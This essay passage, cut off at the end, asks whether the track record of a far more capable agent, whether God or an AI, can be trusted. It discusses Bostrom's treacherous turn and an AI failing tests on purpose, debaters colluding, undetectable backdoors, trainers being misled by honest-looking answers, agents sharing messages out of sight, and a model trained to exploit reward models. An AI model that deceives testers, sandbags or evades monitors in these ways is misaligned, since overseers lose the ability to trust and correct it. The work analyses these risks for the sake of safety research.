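Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, no longer blames skeptical theism. He now accepts that its modest forms, which claim only that the reasons we know of may not be representative of all the reasons there are, don't undermine trust in God's word. He relies instead on the amount of inscrutable evil in the world and on what God has done in the past. Assuming for the sake of argument that the Christian God exists, he reasons as follows:

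1. The world contains a vast amount of inscrutable evil.
2. If God exists and the world is like this, *opaque theism* is true: God's mind is so much greater than ours that we generally have little understanding of why he acts as he does.
3. God has a record of deceiving people about the future.
4. If opaque theism is true and God has such a record, his statements about the future are not a source of knowledge.
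5. Therefore, God's statements about the future are not a source of knowledge.

Wielenberg thinks God's record and the opacity of his reasons together take away the support a promise would normally give, though they don't show that God's promises are false. He compares this to ordering coffee. A customer is entitled to assume that the waiter won't poison her. But if the waiter had already poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons she couldn't understand, she could no longer assume this, or believe him when he said the coffee was fine.

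Each half of the argument would be weaker alone. If God had deceived people in the past, but always for the same known reason, believers could check whether that reason applied to his latest promise. Wielenberg says that if God's reasons were obscure but he had never deceived anyone, believers could perhaps infer from his record that he was reliable.

Most Christians would reject the third step. Wielenberg's best example is from Matthew 24, where Jesus describes the end of the age and tells his disciples that "this generation" will not pass away until it has all taken place. They died without seeing it. Some Christians say that the events happened in a less obvious form, and others say that Jesus meant a later generation. Wielenberg finds both readings unnatural and thinks it simpler to suppose that Jesus deceived his disciples, perhaps for their own good. He also counts the Incarnation as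 a disguise, since many reasonable people took Jesus for an ordinary man. A non-Christian can say that Jesus was mistaken about the end of the age and not deceiving anyone, but a record of mistakes would be no more reassuring than a record of deception.

A believer can also resist the first step by explaining enough of the world's evils. Wielenberg says that if we understood God's reasons for everything except the fawn, we could reasonably assume that he had a reason for that too. Wielenberg is treating part of God's past conduct as evidence about the rest, as he does with the record of deception.

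Law doubts that a good record would help. He imagines a man called Bert who makes ten statements, seven of which you can check and find to be true. Ordinarily you would believe the other three. But suppose that, for all you know, Bert is a confidence trickster who told you seven truths so that you would believe three lies. The seven truths would give you no reason to believe the rest. If God could have an unseen reason to do the same, his record of telling the truth gives you no reason to believe his other statements either.

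A bad record is more informative than a good one. Honest people and tricksters both tell the truth when someone can check, so a confirmed truth does little to tell them apart. An honest person would seldom lie, so a discovered lie shows at least that the speaker is willing to deceive. It also shows that he either couldn't hide the lie or didn't bother, as a competent trickster would have.

### Good behaviour under test

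One proposal for making a very capable AI safe is to keep it in a closed environment, called a box, and release it only if it behaves well in repeated tests. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom objects that an AI with harmful goals would also behave well in the box, in order to be released. It would reveal those goals only "when it no longer matters whether we find out". Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*.

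Bostrom's AI could also deceive its testers by failing difficult tests on purpose, so that nobody would worry about its abilities. It might even misbehave and let its makers destroy it, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. If it guessed that they would try to read its mind, it might adjust its thinking in advance.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument with skeptical theism. Rowe infers that some evils are pointless because they seem so, and people who want to test an AI in a box infer that it is friendly because it seems so. Wykstra, a skeptical theist, objects to the first inference and Bostrom to the second, both on the ground that a much greater mind may have purposes we can't see in what it does. Skeptical theists think these hidden purposes may be good, while Bostrom fears they may be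 harmful.

Danaher then asks what follows if we take the treacherous turn seriously. If an AI could hide its intelligence, one might already be doing so. His examples are IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and Google's self-driving car, which might be waiting for people to trust them with hospitals and motorways. He sees two ways to respond.

One response is to call this distrust of past behaviour absurd. People rely successfully on past experience of machines all the time, and someone who refused to would be like Hume's sceptic, who can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has. On this view, we should abandon or revise the idea of a treacherous turn and go back to careful testing. That would remove an important part of the case for worrying about AI, though Danaher stresses that the rest could survive.

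The other response is to accept the possibility, since we know very little about what a far more intelligent mind might do, and perhaps it only looks absurd to us. On this view, Bostrom isn't worried enough, and people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. AI's short-term benefits would not be reassuring, because they could be part of the deception. Danaher adds that an AI may deserve even more suspicion than God, because testers see the AI only in an artificial environment, whereas if God made everything, then everything people experience is some evidence of his character.

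Danaher doesn't choose between the responses. He concludes that both sides need to agree on how likely a possibility must be before it is worth taking seriously.

The comparison with the sunrise is weak because an AI with harmful goals could gain a great deal from our expecting it to be harmless, whereas the sun gains nothing from our expecting it to rise. Unlike Hume's sceptic, Bostrom gives a specific reason to distrust a particular kind of evidence.

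The choice is also less stark than Danaher makes it. A clean medicine trial was worth more the less likely perfect mimicry was. Similarly, a good test result for Watson could be worth a lot while the same result for a superintelligence was worth almost nothing. Nobody had to distrust every machine in 2015 in order to distrust a much more capable one later. The difficulty is knowing which kind of machine one is testing, because a machine that pretends to be stupid looks like one that is too stupid to pretend. (Researchers have since begun to measure whether AI systems behave differently when they are under test.)

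### When a record counts

Bert's seven truths were no evidence of his honesty because he knew which of his statements you could check. Suppose instead that he made ten statements, three of them lies, and you then picked seven at random to check. You would miss all three lies only one time in 120, so if all seven were true, that would be strong evidence that he had not told three lies. A long record of good behaviour is therefore much stronger evidence if the agent couldn't tell which parts anybody would examine. Random checks would not help the doctors, because the being with the medicine can fake whatever they choose to check after they have chosen it.

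A record can also count as evidence if it dates from before the agent understood that it was being judged. Bostrom thinks there may be a short period before an AI first realises that it would benefit from deceiving people. Suppose that in this period a well-meaning AI would pass a certain test 90% of the time and an ill-meaning one 30% of the time. A pass would raise the testers' confidence that the AI means well from 70% to about 88%. Once the ill-meaning AI understood the test, it too would pass 90% of the time, and a pass would leave their confidence at 70%. If the testers thought it equally likely that the AI had or hadn't reached this point, a pass would raise their confidence to about 78%. Danaher notes Bostrom's warning that the AI might quickly hide this realisation, so the testers could easily go on counting passes that were no longer evidence of good intentions.

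A weak agent may be unable to fake much, but it also has the most to gain from seeming kind, so its early record is good evidence that it means well only where it knew of no advantage in being kind. A lodger who can't afford to move may be polite to his landlady for years because she could throw him out. His politeness is little evidence of how he would treat her if he owned the house. If he had once found her purse in the street, believed that nobody had seen him, and returned it with the money still in it, that would be better evidence.

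Good behaviour after an agent becomes powerful can be better evidence than good behaviour before, because an ill-meaning agent that was only waiting until nobody could stop it no longer has a reason to wait. Suppose the being has been strong enough for ten years to take over the country. Suppose also that a well-meaning being would never do so, while an ill-meaning one would have a 20% chance of doing so each year. Only about 11% of ill-meaning beings would hold back for all ten years, so doctors who began 70% confident that the being means well should now be about 96% confident. But if the being is in no hurry, or wants something it can get only from people who trust it, it might well have held back even if it was ill-meaning, and the doctors would have learned hardly anything.

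Intentions can also change. Suppose an early record makes observers 95% sure that an agent meant well at the time, and they think there is an 80% chance that its aims have stayed the same. If its aims have changed, they give it a 50% chance of meaning well, because they don't know in which direction the aims changed. They should then be 86% sure that it means well now. The less they know about what has happened to the agent since then, the closer that figure gets to 50%.

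All of this assumes that the record is genuine. The doctors' only evidence of the being's thousands of cures in the neighbouring country is hospital files and patients' memories. The being can rewrite the files, and possibly the memories too, so it could have invented the whole history last week. A useful record would have to date from before the being could forge one, and the doctors would have to know that the being had had no access to it since.

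## Is there anything that an agent of unlimited power cannot fake?

The being can forge hospital files, but people can check some claims without relying on anyone's records. The doctors may not believe the being when it says that 2,021 is not prime. But if it adds that 2,021 is 43 times 47, they can do the multiplication themselves, and its reasons for telling them don't matter. For this kind of evidence *f* is zero, because no being, however clever, can find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make a prime.

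Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. László Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) illustrates this with a fable. King Arthur orders Merlin, who is "infinitely intelligent but never trusted", to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple like each other. Merlin sees at once that it can't be done. Arthur could not check every possible set of marriages in the lifetime of the universe, so Merlin finds a shorter proof that Arthur can check quickly, a group of 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies.

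Arthur then asks for a seating plan that puts no knight next to an enemy. Merlin sees that this is impossible too, but he can't find a short proof and has no other way to show it, so Arthur locks him in a cave.

### Proof by questioning

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that someone in Merlin's position could prove more if the other person asked questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), described a kind of proof in which the recipient must question the prover and accept a very small chance of being wrong. Babai independently proposed a similar system.

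In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier*, who can do only a reasonable amount of calculation, that a claim is true. An honest prover will almost certainly convince the verifier of a true claim, and the verifier will almost certainly reject a false one "no matter what the prover does" (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, 1991). This second condition, called *soundness*, does not depend on the prover's intentions.

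Goldreich and his co-authors give an example about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Suppose the being shows a doctor two maps of friendships among 1,000 people, with numbers instead of names. It claims that the maps are really different, so that no renumbering of the people would turn one into the other. With six people, for instance, one map might be a ring of six friends and the other two separate triangles. Everyone has two friends on both maps, but no renumbering turns a ring into two triangles. With 1,000 people, the number of possible renumberings has more than 2,500 digits, so the doctor can't try them all. She can do this instead:

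1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. She renumbers the people on that map at random and shows the being the result.
3. The being says which map she started from.
4. She compares its answer with the coin, then repeats the test with a new toss and a new renumbering.

If the maps are different, the renumbered map matches only one of them, and the being can always say which. If they are the same, she was equally likely to produce any given renumbered map from either one, so the being can only guess. Its chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

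Because the mimicry was perfect, everything the doctors saw was equally likely under either hypothesis. Here the doctor has put the being in the same position. If the maps are the same, what she shows it is equally likely whichever way the coin fell, so even unlimited intelligence can't use it to work out how the coin fell.

Her prior trust hardly matters either, because if she trusts the being less, she can ask it more questions. If she starts out thinking there is only a 1% chance that it is telling the truth about the maps, 20 correct answers should make her more than 99.99% sure that it is. If she starts at one in a million, 20 correct answers would bring her only to about 51%, but another 20 would make her almost certain.

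This is an exception to the claim that a judge can rely only on trust. But the doctor has learned only that the maps are different. A poisoner whose claim about the maps was true could pass the test just as easily.

### How one lie leads to another

In December 1989, researchers found protocols that could prove far more. According to Babai, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced one by e-mail on 13 December. On 26 December, Adi Shamir announced that interactive proofs could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a version of the board game Go with a limited number of moves if both players played perfectly.

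Interactive proofs with one prover can't go beyond PSPACE. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course, explains that a computer with a moderate amount of memory can calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier, so it can answer the question without a prover. The two classes are equal, written IP = PSPACE.

The protocols turn a question into a sum. To show that there is no acceptable seating plan, Merlin shows that the number of acceptable plans is zero. To see how the method catches a liar, take the expression *x* + *y* + *xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. Suppose the being says they add up to 7.

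The doctor asks it to add up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and give her the result as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 3*x* + 1, which gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 4 when *x* is 1. The being can't use this formula, because 1 and 4 add up to 5, not 7. It has to invent one whose values add up to 7, such as 3*x* + 2. She then picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for *x*, say 400. The false formula gives 1,202, but she can work out for herself that the right value is 1,201. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right value.

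She could have added up four numbers herself. With 100 unknowns, she would have to add more than 10<sup>30</sup> values, which no doctor could do. But each round removes one unknown. A being that lied about the first total will almost certainly have to lie about a total of fewer values in every later round, until only one value is left, which she can calculate herself.

### Unlimited calculation and unlimited control

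If the doctor's questions followed a fixed rule, the being could work them out in advance. According to Goldreich and his co-authors, interactive proofs would then prove nothing that a written proof couldn't. The graph test depends on her coin and also on her memory. An agent that can interfere with either can pass the test with a false claim:

| What the being can do | How it cheats | Chance of passing 20 rounds if the maps are the same |
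|---|---|---|
| Calculate without limit | It guesses | About 1 in a million |
| Make the coin land heads 90% of the time | It always gives the answer for heads | About 12% |
| See the coin | It gives the matching answer | 100% |
| Erase the doctor's memory of a wrong answer | It guesses again until it is right | 100%, after about 40 guesses |

The coin tosses can sometimes be public. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, Merlin sees every toss after it lands. Babai and Moran (1988) report a proof by Goldwasser and Sipser that this version can prove just as much as the one with secret tosses, though the test has to change. A woman can convince a sceptic that she holds 600 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle, rather than 300, by letting him draw numbers and producing the matching tickets. She can see each number once he has drawn it, but she mustn't be able to predict or choose it.

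For this reason, Babai and Moran insist that the verifier has to toss the coins. They note that this makes the result hard for third parties to accept. If the doctor publishes a list of 20 correct answers, a stranger can't tell whether she tossed a coin or made up the list with the being's help.

Erasing the verifier's memory has a close parallel in a proof by Goldreich and colleagues. The proof shows that a prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are the same without revealing how they match. It uses a machine that isn't given the match but can run the verifier as a program. The machine guesses what the verifier will ask next, and if it guesses wrong, it discards the attempt and runs the round again. It needs two attempts per round on average, and its final record has exactly the same probabilities as the record of a genuine conversation. A real verifier's record therefore can't reveal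 the match, because the machine could have produced the same record without the match.

A being that could restart the doctor and erase her memory would be in the same position as the machine. The doctor would remember 20 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. If she starts at even odds that the maps are different and thinks there is a 10% chance that the being can restart her, 20 correct answers should make her about 91% sure that they are different. A thousand more correct answers would not make her any surer, because a being with this power could produce those too.

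Unlimited calculation and unlimited control over the observer are therefore different powers, though "all-powerful" covers both. Soundness holds however intelligent the prover is, but it assumes that the prover can affect the verifier only by sending her messages. An unlimited intelligence that could reach us only by radio could not make the graph test come out wrong. The forum sceptic's imagined being could, and so could Descartes's deceiver, who might make the doctor miscount the correct answers. Her coin and her memory work as an outside channel only while the being does not tamper with them.

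She also needs a claim she can state exactly. "This medicine cures cancer" is a claim about human bodies, and nobody knows how to turn it into a statement about graphs or sums. If the doctors had a complete mathematical model of a human cell, the being might prove to them what the medicine would do in the model, even if the calculation was far too long for them to repeat. But they would still need experiments to find out whether real cells behaved like the model, and the being can forge the results.

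### Two rivals in front of a judge

The doctors might learn more if they had a second being that wanted to expose the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes this for AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems answer a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

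In one of their examples, Alice tells a judge how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. The judge can't count them all. If Bob thinks she is lying, he asks her for the count in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of them is false too, and Bob points to it. She then has to divide that half in the same way. Even if the range contains a trillion numbers, 40 divisions reduce the dispute to one number, and the judge can test whether that number is prime.

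Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. They call these results "analogies only", because they don't expect practical machine-learning methods to solve every problem in that class. Human judges may also favour whatever they already believe. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which a program acting as judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debating programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

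The debaters in the experiment could choose which pixels to reveal, but they couldn't change them. "AI Safety via Debate" says that debate works only if what the debaters reveal can't be a lie. Two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it. The doctors' scans are like the pixels, except that the being can change them. A rival being could tell the doctors that a scan was false, but they would need some genuine evidence to know which being to believe.

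Later work extended the theory to debaters with limited computing power. But in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) again assume two all-powerful debaters, neither of whom the judge trusts, and study how much of the debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a billion steps, the judge has to read just 33 bits (zeros or ones). Thirty identify the step Bob chose, and three are enough to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

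The rivalry between the debaters protects the judge in this model, so she doesn't need to toss coins. But if Bob secretly wants Alice to win, he will point to a correct step, and the judge will accept a false answer. Suppose she starts at even odds that Alice is right and thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob is on Alice's side. If a real rival would always find an error, Bob's failure to find one should make her about 95% sure of Alice's answer. Further debates between the same two can't make her any surer. She still has to believe that they are opponents, though she no longer has to believe that either of them means well.

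Scoring the debate so that only one side can win is supposed to keep the two sides opponents. This works if they care most about winning, but two poisoners who cared more about getting people to take the medicine would agree on which of them should lose.

Keeping the agents apart can help. Babai describes how proofs with two provers who can't communicate can settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. The verifier asks the first prover many questions and then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. If the answers differ, both provers lose. Police use a similar method when they question suspects in separate rooms. But somebody has to make sure the agents really are isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board.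 The doctors would be even worse off, because an all-powerful being could play both debaters.

### Tampering that no test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented interactive proofs, also helped prove a result that favours the forger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a firm to train a machine-learning model, such as one that decides who gets a loan. A dishonest firm could give the model a *backdoor*, which would let anyone who knew the secret get the decision they wanted by making a tiny change to a loan application.

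They prove two main results. One applies to any model, but assumes that the customer can only feed it inputs and look at its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, the firm can add a backdoor so that no customer with a realistic amount of computing power could find even one input on which the honest and dishonest models disagree. (Digital signatures are the method computers use to confirm who sent a message.)

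In the other result, the customer can see everything inside the model and all the data the firm trained it on, but still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This result covers only some training methods, and it depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

*f* is therefore practically equal to *g* for every test the customer can feasibly run. If she was 70% sure the firm was honest, she should still be about 70% sure after testing the model for a year. The firm only has to set a problem she can't solve in a reasonable time. This doesn't take unlimited power, or even special cleverness once the firm knows the method.

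This doesn't contradict the results about interactive proofs. In the graph test, the being had to answer questions that it could answer reliably only if its claim was true. The firm just hands over a model, and the customer has to look for faults on her own.

She may still be able to protect herself. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that one can sometimes remove a backdoor's effects without finding out whether there is one. They build on an older idea that Babai describes about faulty programs. If a program gives the right answers to most questions, and the right answers follow a simple enough pattern, a user can work out the answer to one question from the answers to others.

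Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but someone has tampered with the model so that it gives 7 when the input is 500. A customer who wants the answer for 500 can get it even if she doesn't know about the tampering. She picks a random number, say 212, and asks about 212 and 712 instead. The model answers 636 and 2,136, which differ by 1,500, the correct answer. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, and each of her questions is equally likely to be any input, her result will be right at least 98% of the time. She can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

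The method depends on a pattern in the right answers, which the firm doesn't control. The 2024 paper covers answers that are close to a straight-line formula, a polynomial, or another class of mathematically simple functions. Nobody knows whether the right answers about loans, or about what is good for people, have a pattern like that. The method also works only if the model is already right most of the time.

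The doctors could try something similar if they suspected that the being had poisoned only the bottle labelled for the prime minister. Shuffling the labels on 10,000 bottles would cut her risk to 1 in 10,000 without anyone identifying the poison. But some other patient would get the poisoned bottle, and shuffling would be useless if the being had poisoned every bottle.

### Who checks the checking tools?

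A dishonest maker can also tamper with the tools that people use for inspection. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave an example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a form that a computer can run. Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a secret entrance to another program while translating it, and copies this behaviour into new versions of itself. Somebody could then read every line of the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

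Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from code they have reason not to trust. He built a compiler that hid a secret entrance and let some colleagues copy it. They never found the entrance, but the mimicry wasn't quite perfect, because they noticed that the compiler grew every time it compiled itself.

David Wheeler set out an answer in work published in 2009. A tester first translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler made by someone else. The result won't look the same as the suspect compiler, because different compilers translate the same instructions in different ways, but the two should do the same job if the suspect compiler matches its source code. The tester then uses the new version to translate the source code again and compares the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit. If they are identical, the suspect compiler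 does what its source code specifies. If they differ, something is wrong, though it may be an innocent difference in the test setup.

The second compiler can be dishonest in other ways, as long as it has no tricks that affect this translation. Suppose a programmer thinks that an honest compiler would always pass Wheeler's test, and that a dishonest one would pass only if the second compiler had the same trick, which she considers 1% likely. A match multiplies the odds that the suspect compiler is honest by 100, so her confidence should rise from 70% to about 99.6%. She can make a shared trick less likely by choosing the second compiler after the first is finished, when the first compiler's maker can no longer prepare for her choice.

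Passing the test shows only that the source code accurately describes the compiler. Someone still has to read and understand the source code, because any harmful instructions in it will be in the compiler too. The test also requires the second compiler to be independent. If one company had secretly written every compiler on the market, they could all contain the same trick, and a match would be no evidence that the compiler was free of it.

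## Can intentions be learned by a route that the agent does not control?

Wheeler's test works because a compiler has source code that people can read. The being has no such document listing what it wants, which suggests an objection to judging anything by its maker's intentions. People can't observe intentions, so they have to infer them from what someone says and does. Telling the doctors to judge the medicine by the being's intentions is therefore like telling a jury to convict whoever is guilty, which is good advice that nobody can follow without already knowing the answer.

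The objection is correct that an intention is a conclusion, not a piece of evidence. The original claim still holds because it is about the trust the doctors had before the trial, which could rest on another kind of evidence. But if only a feeling supports their 70%, their verdict on the medicine is no better founded than that feeling. They need evidence about the being's aims that the being did not arrange. They might look for it in what the being is willing to give up, where it came from, or what goes on inside it.

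### Sacrifices that a poisoner would not make

A roofer who offers a ten-year guarantee is more believable than one who only promises good work, because the guarantee costs a careful roofer little but would commit a careless one to years of unpaid repairs.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that such a signal must be easier to produce for people who have the quality it is supposed to show than for people who lack it.

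In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. If the employer requires 1.5 units, a less productive worker who got that much education would have 0.5 left after subtracting its cost, so he does better to skip it and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so she gets the education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups this way, whereas everybody would meet a lower requirement and nobody would meet a higher one.

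Such signals can be wasteful. If the two groups were the same size and no one could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than either group has left in the example.

Suppose that getting the medicine accepted is worth 10 to the being, whatever its intentions. If sending a signal meant giving up 4 for a well-meaning being and 12 for a poisoner, only the well-meaning being would send it, and the doctors could tell which they were dealing with. They would learn nothing from a signal that required either being to give up 4, however impressive the sacrifice looked, because both would send it. And if poisoning the country were worth 20 to the poisoner, it would give up the 12 as well. The doctors therefore need some idea of how much the worst kind of being stands to gain.

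Ordinary sacrifices can't reveal the intentions of an all-powerful being. Such a being could burn a mountain of gold outside the hospital and make another one afterwards. The poisoner would lose nothing by doing this, so it would do it for any gain at all.

Spence's employers also find out how productive people are some time after hiring them, and they drop any belief about education that turns out to be wrong. But if the doctors came to believe that only kind beings burn gold, a poisoner could keep faking the patients' recovery, and the doctors would never discover their mistake.

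Weaker agents have the opposite difficulty, because they may lack the resources to send a convincing signal. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies signaling theory to companies that develop AI. She argues that a public commitment to ethics can't by itself signal ethical intent, and would do so only if the companies that made such commitments reliably behaved better. One of her tests of a signal is how hard it would be to send without doing what it stands for. Signals that take more resources to send are harder to fake, but a company that sent them might lose to competitors that didn't. She adds that companies don't choose which of their actions other people learn from, since anything visible can serve as a signal.

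### Giving up power

Even a being that could have anything it liked would lose something by giving up the power to get it. Suppose the being offers to give up control over scans, blood samples and patients for ever. This offer meets Spence's condition because a poisoner would lose more by it than a well-meaning being with a real cure. The poisoner would lose its chance to poison people unnoticed, while the well-meaning being would lose little, because an honest trial would show that its cure worked.

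Suppose that 60% of well-meaning beings would give up their power, and so would 10% of ill-meaning ones, because they had another plan. If the doctors saw the being give up its power, their trust should rise from 70% to about 93%. If it refused, their trust should fall to about 51%. It wouldn't fall further, because a kind being might have a good reason to refuse, such as wanting to keep the power to stop an epidemic.

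The surrender the doctors saw may have been fake, because the being can pretend to have become weak, like a pianist who plays badly on purpose. A poisoner could announce that its powers were gone, fail a few tests and carry on as before, and it would lose nothing. If every ill-meaning being would fake a surrender and only 60% of well-meaning ones would really surrender, an apparent surrender should *lower* the doctors' trust, to about 58%.

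If the doctors could confirm that the being had given up its power, they would hardly need that as a signal, because they could run an honest trial and test the medicine directly, provided the being hadn't already poisoned the reservoirs. Giving up power is more useful as a signal when other people can count what is given up. A government can let foreign inspectors watch it dismantle its missiles, and although it may have hidden some, it can't make new ones at will.

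### What made the agent

Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from *indices*, such as age, which they can't. An agent's origin is an index, because the agent could change its appearance and habits but not the fact of what made it.

The agent could still lie about its origin, so evidence about how it was made is only as reliable as the records kept by someone other than the agent. The doctors have no records, because the being simply turned up. This evidence also couldn't help anyone wondering about a God that nothing had made. It is most promising when people made the agent themselves or watched somebody else make it.

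People use this kind of evidence about dogs. Someone who meets a young Labrador from a long line of guide dogs has good reason, before seeing it do anything, to expect it to be gentle, because most earlier dogs from the same breeders were. The young dog had no influence over how those dogs turned out.

But breeding and training work on behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. A woman scolds her dog whenever she finds it on the sofa, and after a month she never finds it there. The dog may have learned to keep off the sofa, or to keep off only while she is at home. She can scold it only when she is there, so the training favoured neither lesson.

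Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a mathematical account of this for AI. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. They prove that a training method that selects only competent agents, without favouring any of them, may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The agent would pursue that goal competently, so its failure would not look like clumsiness.

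An agent's origin is still some evidence of its intentions. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of a machine, of which 100 are well-meaning and 900 have some other aim. Training eliminates 840 of the 900 because they misbehave at some point. The other 60 survive because behaving well throughout training happens to serve their aims. A machine that survives training is therefore 62.5% likely to be well-meaning, compared with 10% at the start. More training of the same kind would leave the figure at 62.5%. The trainers could raise it only by finding a situation in which the 60 would act differently from the well-meaning machines.

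The figures are invented, and we can't get better ones from the proof, because it shows what *may* happen and not how often. Real training methods are also unlikely to produce two goals with exactly equal probability, even if both fit equally well. They might more often produce whichever is simpler to learn. That would help if the simpler goal was the one the trainers wanted, but they would need other evidence to know whether it was.

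### The diamond and the camera

The dog's owner wouldn't have to guess if she could read its mind. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed something like this for AI. It begins with the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI runs the vault's security with machinery too complicated for the owners to follow, and they watch the room through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, works out what the camera would show if the AI carried out a given plan. The owners say which predicted videos look good, and the AI learns to search for plans that lead to videos they would approve. It will then avoid plans in which a thief visibly walks off with the diamond. But a plan that puts a photograph in front of the camera, or leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, leads to a video that looks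 just as good as one from a plan that protects the real diamond.

The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a complicated enough plan might get around all the cameras. The owners would also have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system.

They suggest asking the AI instead. After someone has tampered with a camera, it no longer shows the room, so the predictor can predict the picture correctly only by taking the tampering into account. In some sense, it already "knows" about the tampering. The owners could add a second part, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where they were sure of the answers, and hope that it also answered correctly in cases they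 couldn't judge.

These questions are about the diamond, not the AI's aims. Christiano and colleagues stress that the owners would not need to decide what the AI was trying to do, or whether it was lying. Likewise, with a reliable reporter attached to the being's mind, the doctors could find out that the medicine was poison and refuse it without knowing why the being had made it.

The owners want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which finds the relevant facts in the predictor's workings and puts them into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and reports that it is in a thief's bag. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. As long as people can see what is going on, the two give the same answers and get the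 same scores. If there is a convincing fake on the pedestal, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there.

Human error makes this worse. Suppose the owners answer 10,000 training questions and get 20 of them wrong. A simulator can match all 10,000 answers, including the mistakes, but a translator matches only 9,980. Training for answers that look right to the owners would therefore favour the simulator over the truthful translator.

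The simulator does what earned it a high score, and it would have given the same answers if the diamond had been safe. The owners are in the same position as the doctors with their clean trial, although nobody has set out to deceive them.

Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both points. If the people evaluating the answers make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible score from them will be a simulator. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the result may still be a simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can *guarantee* an honest agent.

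Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most probable. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough AI gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. Rewarding true answers is therefore reasonable to try, but it can't guarantee honesty about matters the trainers can't check. All of this assumes that the people and the AI describe the world in the same terms. They note that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world.

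People can sometimes make a hidden fact visible. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. With better instruments, trainers could check more of an AI's answers, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that trainers could ever check everything of interest.

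ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to look inside the predictor and distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to. The idea is to learn how the predictor normally arrives at a picture of a diamond, and to raise an alarm when it arrives at the same picture in another way. The owners wouldn't have to understand the other way, but they would have to start from cases they knew were normal, and the doctors have no trial they know to be genuine.

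### Looking for aims that somebody has hidden

Researchers have tested how well inspection works by hiding an aim in an AI model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included the claim, for example, that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

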